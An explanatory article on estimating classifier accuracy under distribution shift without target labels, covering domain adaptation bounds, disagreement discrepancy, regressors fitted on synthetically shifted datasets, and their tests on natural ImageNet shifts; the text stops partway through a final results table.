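A regressor fitted only on shifts of the first feature would learn to predict 75% accuracy at a distance of 4, and it would predict the same for a target at that distance in which only the second feature had moved. Deng and Zheng's Caltech prediction, almost 14 points too low, looks like this kind of mistake. Regression on distance can still work well if the fitting shifts and the target mix harmful and harmless movement in about the same proportions, but no distance formula can show whether they do.

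The last row of the table is a worse problem. Two hospitals could have identical X-rays but different rules for which ones count as pneumonia. Every distance between their inputs would be zero, yet accuracy could be anything, depending on how much the rules differ. In the bound, only $\lambda$ captures this difference. When the labels swap completely, any classifier's source and target errors add up to 1, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound puts no limit on the target error.

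### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Garg and colleagues prove that more unlabeled data or a better distance would not fix this. They consider two different labeling rules that are both compatible with the labeled source data and the unlabeled target data. They then construct a classifier that predicts class 0 on inputs where the first rule makes class 1 more likely than the second rule does, and class 1 where the first rule makes it less likely. This classifier's error is strictly higher under the first rule. Since the available data are the same under both rules, an estimation method must return the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

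If a method could estimate the accuracy of every possible classifier, we could use it to recover the target labels. We would flip a classifier's predictions in a small region of inputs and check whether the estimated accuracy went up. Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for the target.

The theorem is about arbitrary classifiers, and a particular one may be an exception. In Garg and colleagues' example of the two bell curves, label shift and covariate shift give the same error if the classes are equally common in the source and the cut-off lies midway between them. Their statement that the two shifts give different errors for every classifier is therefore slightly too strong. But without target labels, there is no general way to know that a classifier is an exception.

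In the two-feature example, accuracy can depend heavily on the labeling rule. For the target whose first feature forms clusters around 4 and 0, accuracy is 75.0% if the measurements shifted and each example kept its label. It is 93.6% if the same inputs came from a different population in which the chance of each class at any given input value is the same as in the source. At a value of 0.5, for instance, the positive class is 88% likely under the source rule, but the negative class is 99.8% likely after a shift in the measurements. Every distance computed from the inputs is the same in both cases because the inputs are identical.

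The standard reply is to assume that the shift belongs to a restricted family in which target accuracy does have a single answer. The most common assumption is covariate shift, which keeps the probability of each label given the input fixed. One can then estimate target error by reweighting the source examples,

$$\epsilon_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\right],$$

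so that an error on a kind of input three times as common in the target counts three times. This works only if the source contains every kind of input found in the target. When a discriminator can separate the two datasets almost perfectly, few source examples resemble target examples, and the estimate rests on those few.

Under label shift, where only the class proportions change, the weights are ratios of class frequencies, which can be estimated from unlabeled target data. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) extends this to populations with several groups whose class proportions change separately. Within each group, the classifier's true and false positive rates are the same as in the source, so only the group sizes and class proportions are new. For example, a group with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 10% has an error of 7.5% if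 half its cases are positive and 9% if a fifth are.

These assumptions give exact answers when they hold, but it is often impossible to tell from the unlabeled data which one does. The same difficulty arises when predicting sets of classes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies methods that output a set of possible classes guaranteed to contain the true class with a chosen probability. If the inputs and the labeling rule can both change, a method has to add classes to its sets to keep this guarantee under one possible labeling rule, even though they are unnecessary under another.

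### Tying the distance to the classifier

The domain adaptation bound has to cover every pair of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, including pairs that have nothing to do with the one in use. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, keep one member of the pair fixed. For the classifier under test, $\hat{h}$, and any other classifier $h'$, the disagreement discrepancy is

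$$\Delta(\hat{h},h') = \Pr_T[\hat{h}(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_S[\hat{h}(x)\neq h'(x)].$$

If $h'$ were the true labeling rule, this would be exactly the increase in error from source to target. The true rule is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic, a second classifier that tries to agree with $\hat{h}$ on the source and disagree with it on the target. The critic is linear, and its inputs are either the network's features or its raw outputs. Their bound is

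$$\epsilon_T(\hat{h}) \le \hat{\epsilon}_S(\hat{h}) + \hat{\Delta}(\hat{h},h') + \sqrt{\left(\frac{2}{n_S}+\frac{1}{2n_T}\right)\log\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where the hats on $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$ mark values measured on held-out samples of $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples. With 10,000 of each and $\delta$ = 1%, the sampling term is 3.4 points. With only 68 target examples, the size of the smallest test sets in their experiments, it is at least 18 points.

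In the two-feature example, the Fréchet distance is 4 whichever feature moves, but the discrepancy depends on which one it is. Suppose the critic's only input is the classifier's output, which depends on the first feature alone. When the second feature moves, no critic can disagree with the classifier more often on the target than on the source, so the discrepancy is 0 and the bound gives the correct accuracy of 97.7%. When the first feature moves, the best critic labels everything negative. It disagrees with the classifier on 50% of the source and 75% of the target, so the bound guarantees an accuracy of at least 72.7%. The true accuracy is 75.0%.

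The impossibility result still applies, because the bound holds only if the true increase in error is no larger than the critic's discrepancy. When the labels swap and the inputs stay the same, every critic has a discrepancy of zero, and the bound is 97.7% accuracy for a classifier whose true accuracy is 2.3%. *ODD* (2025) gives a more general bound that allows source and target to have different labeling rules. Its extra term is zero if the rules are the same but, like $\lambda$, requires target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg defend their assumption by arguing that labels in nature are not chosen to make a particular classifier fail. If every simple rule that fits the source labels implies a low target error, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true rule.

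The tests used 11 image benchmarks. The table shows results for networks that were not trained to bring source and target features together. The last column gives the share of shifts on which a method did not overestimate accuracy.

| Method | MAE (points) | Accuracy not overestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 16.7% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% |
| Discrepancy bound, from features | 28.1 | 100% |
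| Discrepancy bound, from outputs | 15.0 | 98.9% |
| Same, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% |

ATC has a smaller average error, but it overestimated accuracy on 70% of the shifts, whereas an unbiased estimate would be too high about half the time. The discrepancy bound tends to underestimate accuracy, and with the full feature vector it is usually too low to be of much use as a prediction.

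Rosenfeld and Garg also predicted that their assumption would fail for domain-adversarial training, which shapes the features so that a discriminator cannot tell source from target. A critic with discrepancy $\Delta$ would yield a discriminator with accuracy $(1+\Delta)/2$, so this training also lowers the discrepancy, whether or not the classifier has become more accurate. For networks trained this way, the share of bounds computed from outputs that were valid fell from 98.9% to 75.0%. An ordinary feature distance should have the same weakness, since the training is designed to make it small.

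A weak critic is also a problem, because the bound is too optimistic if training fails to find the largest discrepancy. Rosenfeld and Garg cannot maximize disagreement directly, so they train the critic on a smoother substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) argues that such substitutes can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data.

### When the population and the data pipeline both change

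In deployed systems, the labeling rule can appear to change because of a software fault. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) study a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. Users who listen less are more likely to cancel. If recorded listening time drops, users may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. But the drop can also come from a failed join between two database tables that fills in zeros for active users, whose risk of cancelling has not changed.

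Both events lower the same recorded feature. In the second, the true inputs still relate to the labels as before, but the recorded inputs do not, because many users with zero recorded activity are in fact active. Reweighting the source data therefore gives inaccurate estimates. Leest and colleagues compared it with optimal transport, which matches each new example to a labeled old one and assumes that the shift changed the features but not the labels. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1-score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall.

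| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| User behavior | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method is accurate when its own assumption holds, but when both changes happen together, each does worse than assuming that nothing has changed. A synthetic shift that blurs an image and keeps its label resembles the failed join much more than it resembles a change in who uses the service. A regressor fitted on such shifts learns how altered measurements affect accuracy, but it may learn little about the effect of a change in population.

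Leest and colleagues address this problem with information that the shifted features don't contain. They take records from the data pipeline, such as a flag for each failed join, and reproduce the same faults in older labeled data. They then reweight those data to match the new population, using only variables that the faults did not affect. On twelve public datasets with missing values and a changed population, their accuracy estimates were off by 1.70 points on average, compared with 2.55 for reweighting alone, 5.79 for optimal transport, and 3.38 for assuming no change.

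However, the faults in these experiments were simulated, and in the main tests the method was told exactly which ones had occurred. It also still assumes that the remaining features and the labels are related as before, once the unaffected variables are accounted for. In a twelve-week simulation with the streaming data, a failed join affected a substantial share of users in week 6, but repairing it would have improved the model very little. In week 8 the model's performance fell sharply as the cancellation rate nearly doubled, and the method did not detect the drop. The drop also occurred without the simulated faults, and Leest and colleagues could not establish its cause.

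## How is an accuracy regressor trained on synthetically shifted datasets?

Leest and colleagues could reproduce the faults in their data because they had records of them. Someone with unlabeled photographs usually has no such records and has to guess how the photographs differ from the training data. Deng and Zheng make thousands of guesses by altering one labeled dataset in random ways, then fit the regressor on the altered copies.

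### Making the sample sets

Deng and Zheng tried the method on two classification tasks. They trained LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, and ResNet-50, a much larger network, to sort COCO photographs into 12 classes such as bird, bus and person.

Every sample set starts from the same seed set, a collection of labeled images from the source that the classifier did not train on. The MNIST test images are the seed for digits, and the COCO validation images are the seed for photographs. Using training images would make every accuracy in the meta-dataset too high, because a network usually classifies more of them correctly than it would new images from the same source.

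To make a sample set, Deng and Zheng first change the backgrounds. They pick a COCO photograph at random and paste a random patch of it behind every object in the seed set. MNIST digits are easy to cut out of their plain background, and COCO comes with outlines of its objects. Next, they draw three of six image transformations and apply them with random strengths. Deng and Zheng, in *Appendix for Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, give the ranges:

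| Transformation | Effect | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AutoContrast | Makes the darkest pixel black and the lightest white | None to set |
| Rotation | Turns the image | −30 to 30 degrees |
| Color | 0 gives black and white, 1 the original | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Brightness | 0 gives a black image, 1 the original | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Sharpness | 0 gives a blurred image, 1 the original | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Translation | Moves the image sideways or up and down | −150 to 150 pixels |

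Copying the labels works only if the alterations are mild enough that they don't change the image's class. For example, a 6 can be rotated by 30 degrees but not by 180, which would make it a 9. Finally, Deng and Zheng run the classifier on the altered images and record its accuracy against the copied labels.

The digit experiments used 3,000 sample sets, 2,000 to fit the regressor and 1,000 to validate it. The photograph experiments used 1,600, split into 1,000 and 600. The sample sets need no extra labeling, but the classifier has to process every image in them. Each digit set has 10,000 images, as many as the MNIST test set, for a total of 30 million. A second classifier could reuse the same images, but it would need its own regressor because its features and accuracies are different.

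Despite their number, the sample sets also have limited variety. All 3,000 digit sets show the same 10,000 handwritten digits on different backgrounds and at different angles. The handwriting styles and the mix of classes are the same in every set, so the regressor is not fitted on any cases where, for example, one class has become much more common.

### Fitting a line

The simpler of Deng and Zheng's two regressors is the line $\hat{a} = w_0 + w_1 d$, where $d$ is the Fréchet distance. Suppose five sample sets have the invented distances and accuracies below.

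| Sample set | Distance $d_j$ | True accuracy $a_j$ (%) | Accuracy on the fitted line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 89 | 89 |
| 2 | 4 | 81 | 82 |
| 3 | 6 | 77 | 75 |
| 4 | 8 | 67 | 68 |
| 5 | 10 | 61 | 61 |

Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Its slope and intercept are

$$w_1 = \frac{\sum_j (d_j-\bar{d})(a_j-\bar{a})}{\sum_j (d_j-\bar{d})^2}, \qquad w_0 = \bar{a} - w_1\bar{d},$$

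where $\bar{d}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the averages, here 6 and 75. The top of the fraction is −140 and the bottom is 40, so the slope is −3.5 and the intercept is 75 + 3.5 × 6 = 96. Each extra unit of distance costs 3.5 points of accuracy. If a new, unlabeled target lies at a distance of 7, the prediction is 96 − 24.5 = 71.5%.

Deng and Zheng fit the line in their plots with a robust version of this procedure, which gives outlying sample sets less influence. With either version, a straight line can predict accuracies below 0% or above 100%. A target at a distance of 30 would get a predicted accuracy of −9%, so the line is only usable at distances similar to those in the meta-dataset.

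A linear regressor can work only if accuracy falls fairly steadily with distance, which it does on the synthetic sets. The rank correlation between accuracy and distance was about −0.91 both for the digits and for ResNet-50 on the photographs.

### Giving the regressor more than a distance

The second regressor is a small neural network. Its description of a sample set is

$$f = [\text{FD};\ \mu;\ \sigma],$$

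where FD is the Fréchet distance, $\mu$ is the mean feature vector, and $\sigma$ is a compressed version of the covariance matrix. With the 2,048 features of a standard ResNet-50, the full covariance matrix would have more than four million entries, far too many to learn from. Deng and Zheng therefore reduce each row of the matrix to one number by taking a weighted sum of its entries. The weights are the same for every row, and the network learns them along with everything else.

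Suppose there are two features, the rows of the covariance matrix are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and the learned weights are 0.5 and 1. The first row becomes 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 3 and the second becomes 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5. These are the covariances of each feature with half the first feature plus the second. The network keeps only these two numbers from the covariance matrix, apart from what the Fréchet distance still reflects.

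The mean vector is probably the more useful addition. In the earlier two-feature example, a shift of 2 in either feature gave the same Fréchet distance, but only one of the shifts lowered the classifier's accuracy. The mean vector shows which feature moved, so a regressor trained on both kinds of shift can learn which one lowers accuracy. A regressor that uses only the distance could not learn this.

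This description makes the fitting problem much larger. For ResNet-50 it has 1 + 2 × 2,048 = 4,097 numbers, and there are only 1,000 sample sets to fit on. A network could match all 1,000 accuracies exactly without learning anything general. The 600 validation sets guard against this to some extent, but they are made from the same seed images with the same six transformations.

### Results on real test sets

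Deng and Zheng fitted both regressors on synthetic sets only and applied them to five real datasets. USPS contains digits scanned from mail, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed in the street. Pascal, Caltech and ImageNet are collections of photographs, from which they took the 12 classes that their COCO classifier predicts. The table gives accuracies in percent and compares the regressors with a simple method that counts the images on which the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.7.

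| Test set | True accuracy | Confidence above 0.7 | Linear regressor | Neural regressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.46 | 10.09 | 26.28 | 27.52 |
| USPS | 64.08 | 43.60 | 50.14 | 64.11 |
| *RMSE, digits* | | *18.11* | *9.87* | *1.46* |
| Pascal | 86.13 | 88.34 | 83.87 | 87.76 |
| Caltech | 93.40 | 93.28 | 79.77 | 89.39 |
| ImageNet | 88.83 | 90.17 | 83.19 | 91.82 |
| *RMSE, photographs* | | *1.49* | *8.62* | *3.04* |

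The digit results are the more impressive. LeNet-5 normally gets about 99% of MNIST digits right, so a user who simply quoted the source accuracy would have been off by about 35 points on USPS and by more than 70 on SVHN. The neural regressor was off by 0.03 and 2.06. (The 0.03 must be partly luck, since even with 10,000 test images the measured accuracy itself would have a standard error of about half a point.)

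The linear regressor did much worse, and two test sets account for most of its error. Its predictions were 13.6 points too low on Caltech and 13.9 points too low on USPS, but Deng and Zheng discuss only Caltech. Only the neural regressor had an RMSE below 4 points, although the project's website, *Automatic Model Evaluation*, reports this for both.

The line fails on Caltech because plain backgrounds put these photographs far from COCO but make them easy to classify. More data of the same kind would not help. Suppose we add a sixth sample set to the invented five, with a distance of 10 and an accuracy of 91%. The best line becomes $88.5 - 1.625d$, which gives about 72% at a distance of 10, 11 points too high for the fifth sample set and 19 points too low for the new one. The prediction for the target at a distance of 7 also moves, from 71.5% to 77.1%, although the target has not changed.

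The neural regressor predicted 89.4% for Caltech, which is still 4 points too low. Deng and Zheng suggest that the meta-dataset may contain sample sets with simple backgrounds, large distances and high accuracies, so the network learned to predict high accuracy despite a large distance in such cases. This is plausible because a random patch of a COCO photograph will sometimes be plain sky or wall, but they did not test it, for example by removing those sample sets and retraining the network.

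They also tried two other classifiers, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, on the three sets of photographs, with new regressors for each. The errors ranged from 0.55 to 7.78 points, all smaller than the error with ResNet-50 on Caltech.

### What the meta-dataset has to contain

The neural regressor needs much more data than the linear one. The linear regressor learns only two parameters and did well with 50 sample sets. Adding more sets or changing the number of images in each made little difference. The neural regressor did badly with few sample sets and outperformed the linear one only when it had enough of them. It also needed more images per set, probably because means and covariances estimated from few images are inaccurate. A practitioner with a small seed set may therefore be better off with the linear regressor, despite the Caltech result.

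Variety matters as well as quantity. Deng and Zheng compared the full meta-dataset with three poorer ones, using ResNet-50:

- When only the backgrounds changed, both regressors had large errors.
- Three transformations without new backgrounds were also insufficient.
- New backgrounds with a single transformation gave the neural regressor less to learn from than new backgrounds with three, and its predictions were less accurate.

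This makes sense for a method that interpolates. If the sample sets differ only in their backgrounds, the regressor is fitted to a narrow range of accuracies and has to extrapolate outside it. But Deng and Zheng used the true test-set accuracies to make this comparison. A user without target labels could not do the same, and would need another way to decide whether the shifts used to fit the regressor were varied enough.

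A further experiment tested the regressors on real photographs edited with four transformations that do not occur in the meta-dataset. These were covering a square of up to 60 pixels a side with gray, slanting the image, evening out the distribution of light and dark, and changing the color temperature. The regressors had to predict how much the edits lowered the classifier's accuracy. The neural regressor had a smaller error than the linear one on all nine versions of Pascal, Caltech and ImageNet. The linear regressor gave reasonable predictions for six versions and failed on the three Caltech versions, as before. So the regressors can handle some transformations they were not fitted on, at least when these are of the same general type as the old ones, as slanting is similar to rotation.

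### How much can five test sets show?

Deng and Zheng, who call their work an early attempt, used only five real test sets. They explain that they could find hardly any real datasets with the same classes as the source but a different distribution. With two sets of digits and three of photographs, a single lucky or unlucky prediction changes the RMSE a lot.

The photographs are a particularly weak test because the three true accuracies are close together, between 86.1% and 93.4%. Guessing 89.5% for all three would have given an RMSE of 3.00, slightly better than the neural regressor's 3.04. That best guess could only be known in hindsight, but any fixed guess between 86% and 93% would have given an RMSE below 5, far better than the linear regressor's 8.62. The linear regressor also ranked the three sets in reverse order, with Pascal first and Caltech last. The neural regressor correctly put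 Pascal last but swapped the other two. Three sets are too few to say much about ordering, but a strong correlation on 1,600 synthetic sets did not guarantee a correct order on these real ones.

On the photographs, the confidence count with its best threshold did better than both regressors, with an RMSE of 1.49 and the correct order. Identifying that threshold would have required target labels, but a threshold of 0.8, with an RMSE of 2.28, also beat the neural regressor. Only 0.9 did worse than the neural regressor. On the digits, all three thresholds did far worse than either regressor. ATC would have been the natural comparison, but Garg and colleagues published it later. The results therefore don't establish whether the neural regressor beats a sensibly chosen threshold, only that it beats a badly chosen one.

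Deng and Zheng call all five test sets "unseen", but their ResNet-50 had been trained on ImageNet before they adapted it to the 12 COCO classes. ImageNet was therefore new to the regressor but not to the network whose features the regressor relies on. It is hard to say whether this made the accuracy easier to predict. There is no obvious sign that it did, since both regressors had larger errors on ImageNet than on Pascal. Still, the ImageNet result shouldn't count as evidence for targets that are new to the network.

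The remaining tests, on the digits, Pascal and Caltech, show that the method can work on real data, but they are too few to show how often it does. Guillory and colleagues later ran a larger test on natural shifts of ImageNet.

### Where the method stops working

Deng and Zheng state that their main assumption is that the transformations in the meta-dataset approximate the ways real data vary. This fails if the target has entirely different classes, or if it consists of ambiguous images or adversarial ones, which are altered to fool the classifier. True accuracy may then be no better than guessing, and the meta-dataset contains no similar cases. Deng and Zheng propose adding such cases to the meta-dataset, or using a separate detector to reject targets that are too unusual.

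Both proposals are reasonable but incomplete. Someone has to think of a case before adding it. A detector would need to separate unusual targets on which the regressor fails from those on which it works, which is difficult. For example, Caltech lies far from COCO, so a detector based on distance might well reject it, although the neural regressor's prediction was only 4 points off.

They also doubt that a mean and a covariance are the best description of a dataset. Statistics of the whole image may be unsuitable for object detection, in which a network finds several objects within one image. Later researchers have tried other descriptions.

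A more basic objection is that these regressors need labeled data from outside the source distribution, which *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) calls a major drawback. Synthetic sets meet this need only to the extent that altered copies of the source can substitute for labeled target data.

### Learning from the classifier's outputs instead

Researchers working on databases and machine-learning systems, whom Deng and Zheng do not cite, had the same idea at about the same time. They started with the problem of a company that uses a model through a cloud service and may see only the model's outputs, so it has no feature vectors from which to compute a distance. The data are often tables of customers or transactions, and the typical shift is an error, such as a column with half its values missing.

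In *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Machine Learning Models*, Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues (2019) ask a domain expert to list the data errors that are likely to occur. A program inserts these errors into copies of a labeled test set, runs the model on each copy, and records the model's performance along with summary statistics of its outputs, such as percentiles. A regressor then learns to predict the performance from these statistics.

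Suppose a model estimates each loan applicant's probability of default. On clean data, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its outputs are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.90, and its accuracy is 88%. Deleting a third of the incomes changes the percentiles to 0.15, 0.35 and 0.70 and lowers the accuracy to 81%. Each set of percentiles, paired with its accuracy, is one training example for the regressor. When new applications arrive, the lender computes the same three percentiles, and the regressor uses them to predict the model's accuracy.

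The group's poster, *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box ML Models*, reports tests with a logistic regression and a neural network on three datasets, with missing values, numeric outliers, swapped values and adversarial attacks as the simulated shifts. The MAE was 0.01, or one percentage point, in most cases. But the group specified the type of error for the regressor in advance, and the poster leaves combinations of errors and unseen types of shift to future work.

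Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2020), in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data*, also tested their method on errors that nobody had specified in advance. They report that it still outperformed several baselines and predicted performance reliably in most cases, though this doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction for any single dataset. The regressor can also raise an alarm when predicted performance falls below a limit set by the user, which requires less precision than estimating performance exactly.

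Using outputs solves one of the problems with distances. Rukat, Lange and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Data Quality Management for Machine Learning*, give the example of a model that ignores one of its input columns. A change in that column would trigger a system that monitors the inputs, but it cannot affect the predictions. Every percentile of the outputs would therefore stay the same, and the regressor would correctly predict no change in accuracy. The same is true of the harmless shift in the two-feature example.

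Like the distances, the model's outputs stay the same when only the labeling rule changes. They do shift when the classes become more or less common, which can mislead the regressor. If more applicants default than before, the outputs will rise even if the model is as accurate as ever, and a regressor fitted only on data errors may mistake this for the effect of such errors. The regressor also doesn't indicate which records or properties caused a predicted drop in accuracy, as Rukat and colleagues point out.

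They also found that the expert is often unnecessary, because a standard list of common errors works well enough for fitting. *PerformancePredictor*, in a software library from the Spanish bank BBVA, can instead compare the unlabeled new data with the old data, detect which columns have changed, and base its simulated errors on those changes. The shifts used for fitting then resemble the target at least roughly, which Deng and Zheng's random transformations may not. By default, *PerformancePredictor* summarizes the classifier's outputs by 21 percentiles, from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, and predicts performance with a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

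Unlike a linear regression, a random forest can't predict a negative accuracy, because each tree returns values within the range of accuracies it was fitted on. For the same reason, it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest in its training data. If the most damaging simulated error leaves the classifier with 70% accuracy, the forest will never predict less than 70%, even when true accuracy is 40%. According to the documentation, the method cannot detect every drop in performance, though BBVA found that it sometimes worked even when the class proportions had changed.

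Dataiku's *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift*, a later benchmark on ten tabular datasets, tests two such regressors on types of shift they were not trained on. Both are random forests, which the paper calls ExpertRF. Their prediction errors ranged from 0.1 to 21.7 points and averaged 7.1 and 6.4 points over the ten datasets, compared with 6.8 for ATC, which needs no simulated shifts.

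## Do regressors trained on synthetic shifts work on natural shifts?

In their larger test, Guillory and colleagues fitted regressors on corrupted ImageNet photographs and used them to predict accuracy on images that other researchers had collected. The regressors based on distances did well on new kinds of corruption but badly on natural shifts, where the classifier's average confidence predicted accuracy better than any distance did.

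### The experiment

The test covered 12 networks trained on ImageNet. Nine had ordinary training: AlexNet, VGG-19, five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, ResNeXt-101 and WideResNet-101. The other three (AugMix, DeepAugment and a combination of the two) had also trained on artificially altered images. Each network had its own regressor, a straight line

$$\widehat{\text{drop}} = w_0 + w_1 s,$$

where $s$ is a single number that describes the target, such as its Fréchet distance from the source.

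The fitting shifts came from ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to ImageNet images at five strengths. Guillory and colleagues split them into two groups:

- The noise group has 11 corruptions: three kinds of noise, four weather and lighting effects (frost, fog, snow and brightness), and four digital effects such as JPEG compression and pixelation.
- The blur group has eight: motion, defocus, glass, zoom and Gaussian blur, plus speckle noise, spatter and saturation.

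They wanted to keep similar shifts together, so that the shifts in one group would be unlike those used to fit a regressor on the other. The split isn't perfect, since speckle noise is probably a lot like the noises in the noise group.

The natural shifts were six test sets. Three are versions of ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set, and differ in how the images were selected. The others are ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which consists of video frames, ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, and ImageNet-Rendition, which consists of artistic depictions of the same kinds of object. Each method predicted the accuracy of 12 networks on each of the six sets, for a total of 72 predictions. ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs chosen because ImageNet classifiers misclassify them, was tested separately.

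Besides the distances and DoC, the comparison included two other inputs to the regressor. One is the difference in average entropy between source and target, which uses all the class probabilities instead of only the highest. The other is how well a linear model trained on the network's features can tell whether a target image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

### Success on corruptions, failure on natural shifts

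The table gives the MAE in accuracy points for regressors fitted on the noise group. The first three rows need no regressor.

| Method | Blur group | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no drop | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
| DoC, used directly | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| Proxy A-distance | 5.2 | 33.5 | 110.9 |
| Discriminator AUC | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |
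| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| Simple MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| Rotation test | 9.4 | 11.5 | 66.5 |
| Difference of entropies | 4.5 | 7.5 | 52.4 |
| DoC, with regressor | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |

On the blur group, every regressor except the one based on rotation beat average confidence. The Fréchet distance and DoC were nearly tied, so testing only on corruptions would have given no reason to prefer either. On the natural shifts, the Fréchet distance's error tripled and MMD's doubled, while DoC's rose by only about a point.

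This table uses the supplement's figures, which differ slightly from those in the main text. For natural shifts, the main text gives errors of 9.2 points for average confidence and 10.0 for MMD, each with a margin of about two points. MMD may therefore be no worse than average confidence, but it is no better either, despite the extra work. The paper reports that fitted DoC reduces error by 46% compared with average confidence, but the reduction is 43% with the supplement's figure.

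DoC has most of its advantage even without the regressor. Used directly, with no synthetic shifts, it had an error of 7.2 points on the natural test sets, which was already better than every distance. The regressor reduced that error by 2.2 points. It can help because accuracy often falls by more than confidence does. In the first section's invented example, Model A lost 14 points of confidence and 16 points of accuracy on Target 2. A line with a slope of 1.15 would predict an accuracy drop of 16.1 points. Guillory and colleagues found that even with the regressor, nearly all the predictions for natural shifts were too optimistic.

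The errors behind these averages vary widely between test sets. Average confidence was within 5 points of the true accuracy on the video frames and on one version of ImageNet-V2, but much further off on the sketches and renditions. Fitted DoC roughly halved the error on each natural shift, but its error on the sketches and renditions was still larger than the error of average confidence on the other four test sets. Only the sketches and renditions consist largely of drawings and other artwork, which may be a harder kind of shift than a change of camera or photographer.

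DoC was worse than average confidence on two of the eight blur corruptions, defocus blur and Gaussian blur, and Guillory and colleagues had no explanation for this. In another comparison, DoC with a single ResNet-101 predicted accuracy better than an ensemble of five ResNets, although such ensembles had been the best method in an earlier study of confidence under distribution shift.

### A good correlation with the wrong slope

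The result for proxy A-distance looks strange. Its error on natural shifts was 33.5 points, ten points worse than predicting no drop at all. Yet when Guillory and colleagues plotted each measure against the true drops on natural shifts, the two measures based on discriminators had the strongest correlations after the confidence-based ones. (These correlations pool all 12 networks, which raises problems of its own.)

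Correlation tells us how closely the points follow some straight line, but a regressor has to use one particular line, and it learned that line from corruptions. Suppose three corruptions have proxy A-distances of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 and lower accuracy by 20, 38 and 56 points. The fitted line is

$$\widehat{\text{drop}} = -52 + 60\,d_A.$$

Now suppose three natural shifts have distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 and lower accuracy by 10, 20 and 30 points. The correlation between distance and drop is perfect here too, but the line through these points has a slope of 33, compared with 60 for the corruptions. The line from the corruptions predicts drops of −22, −4 and 14 points, which would mean that accuracy improves on two of the three targets. Its average error is 24 points, while predicting no drop would give an average error of 20.

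The numbers are invented, but something similar probably happened in the experiment. Proxy A-distance cannot exceed 2, so once a discriminator can easily recognize corrupted images, a small increase in distance may go with a large loss of accuracy. A line fitted to such points is steep and gives absurd predictions when the distance is much smaller. The results on natural shifts also had a standard deviation of 19 points for proxy A-distance, compared with 4 for the Fréchet distance.

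Guillory and colleagues attribute the regressors' failure on natural shifts to overfitting to the synthetic ones. That is true in a loose sense, but a line with two parameters can't memorize dozens of corrupted datasets. It has learned a relationship that holds for corruptions but not for the natural test sets, so more corrupted data of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) also suggests, though indirectly, that corruptions are a poor substitute for natural shifts. It examines whether networks that handle a synthetic shift better than expected from their ordinary accuracy also do so on natural shifts. Some synthetic shifts were more predictive than others, but none correlated highly with all the natural shifts. Networks trained on brightness changes, saturation changes or two kinds of blur had no significant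 advantage on re-collected datasets. The evidence is indirect because the paper compares networks, whereas a regressor has to compare datasets.

### Photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them

On ImageNet-A, the regressor based on proxy A-distance had an average error of 110.9 points. Two accuracies cannot differ by more than 100 points, so some of its predictions must have been below 0% or above 100%. Predictions above 100% are more likely, because the true drop was about 87 points and an average error of 111 points fits a predicted rise of about 24 points. The alternative, a predicted drop of almost 200 points, would be hard to get from a distance that cannot exceed 2. Limiting the predictions to between 0% and 100% would have removed the impossible values, but the predictions would still have been useless.

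The Fréchet distance did better, but its error was still 71.3 points, which suggests that it predicted a drop of about 15 points when the true drop was 87. A distance can be expected to fail on a target like ImageNet-A. The dataset consists of ordinary, unaltered photographs, so there is no reason for its features to be extremely far from those of ImageNet. Its images are distinctive because they fall on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary, which the distance does not measure.

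Fitted DoC was the only method that clearly beat average confidence on ImageNet-A, but its error of 38.8 points is still far too large to be useful. The classifiers were often confident about images they got wrong.

### Other fitting shifts

Guillory and colleagues repeated the test with regressors fitted on either the blur group or the six natural test sets. The table gives the MAE in points.

| Method | Blur → noise | Blur → natural | Blur → ImageNet-A | Natural → noise | Natural → blur | Natural → ImageNet-A |
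|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 8.7 | 47.6 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 47.6 |
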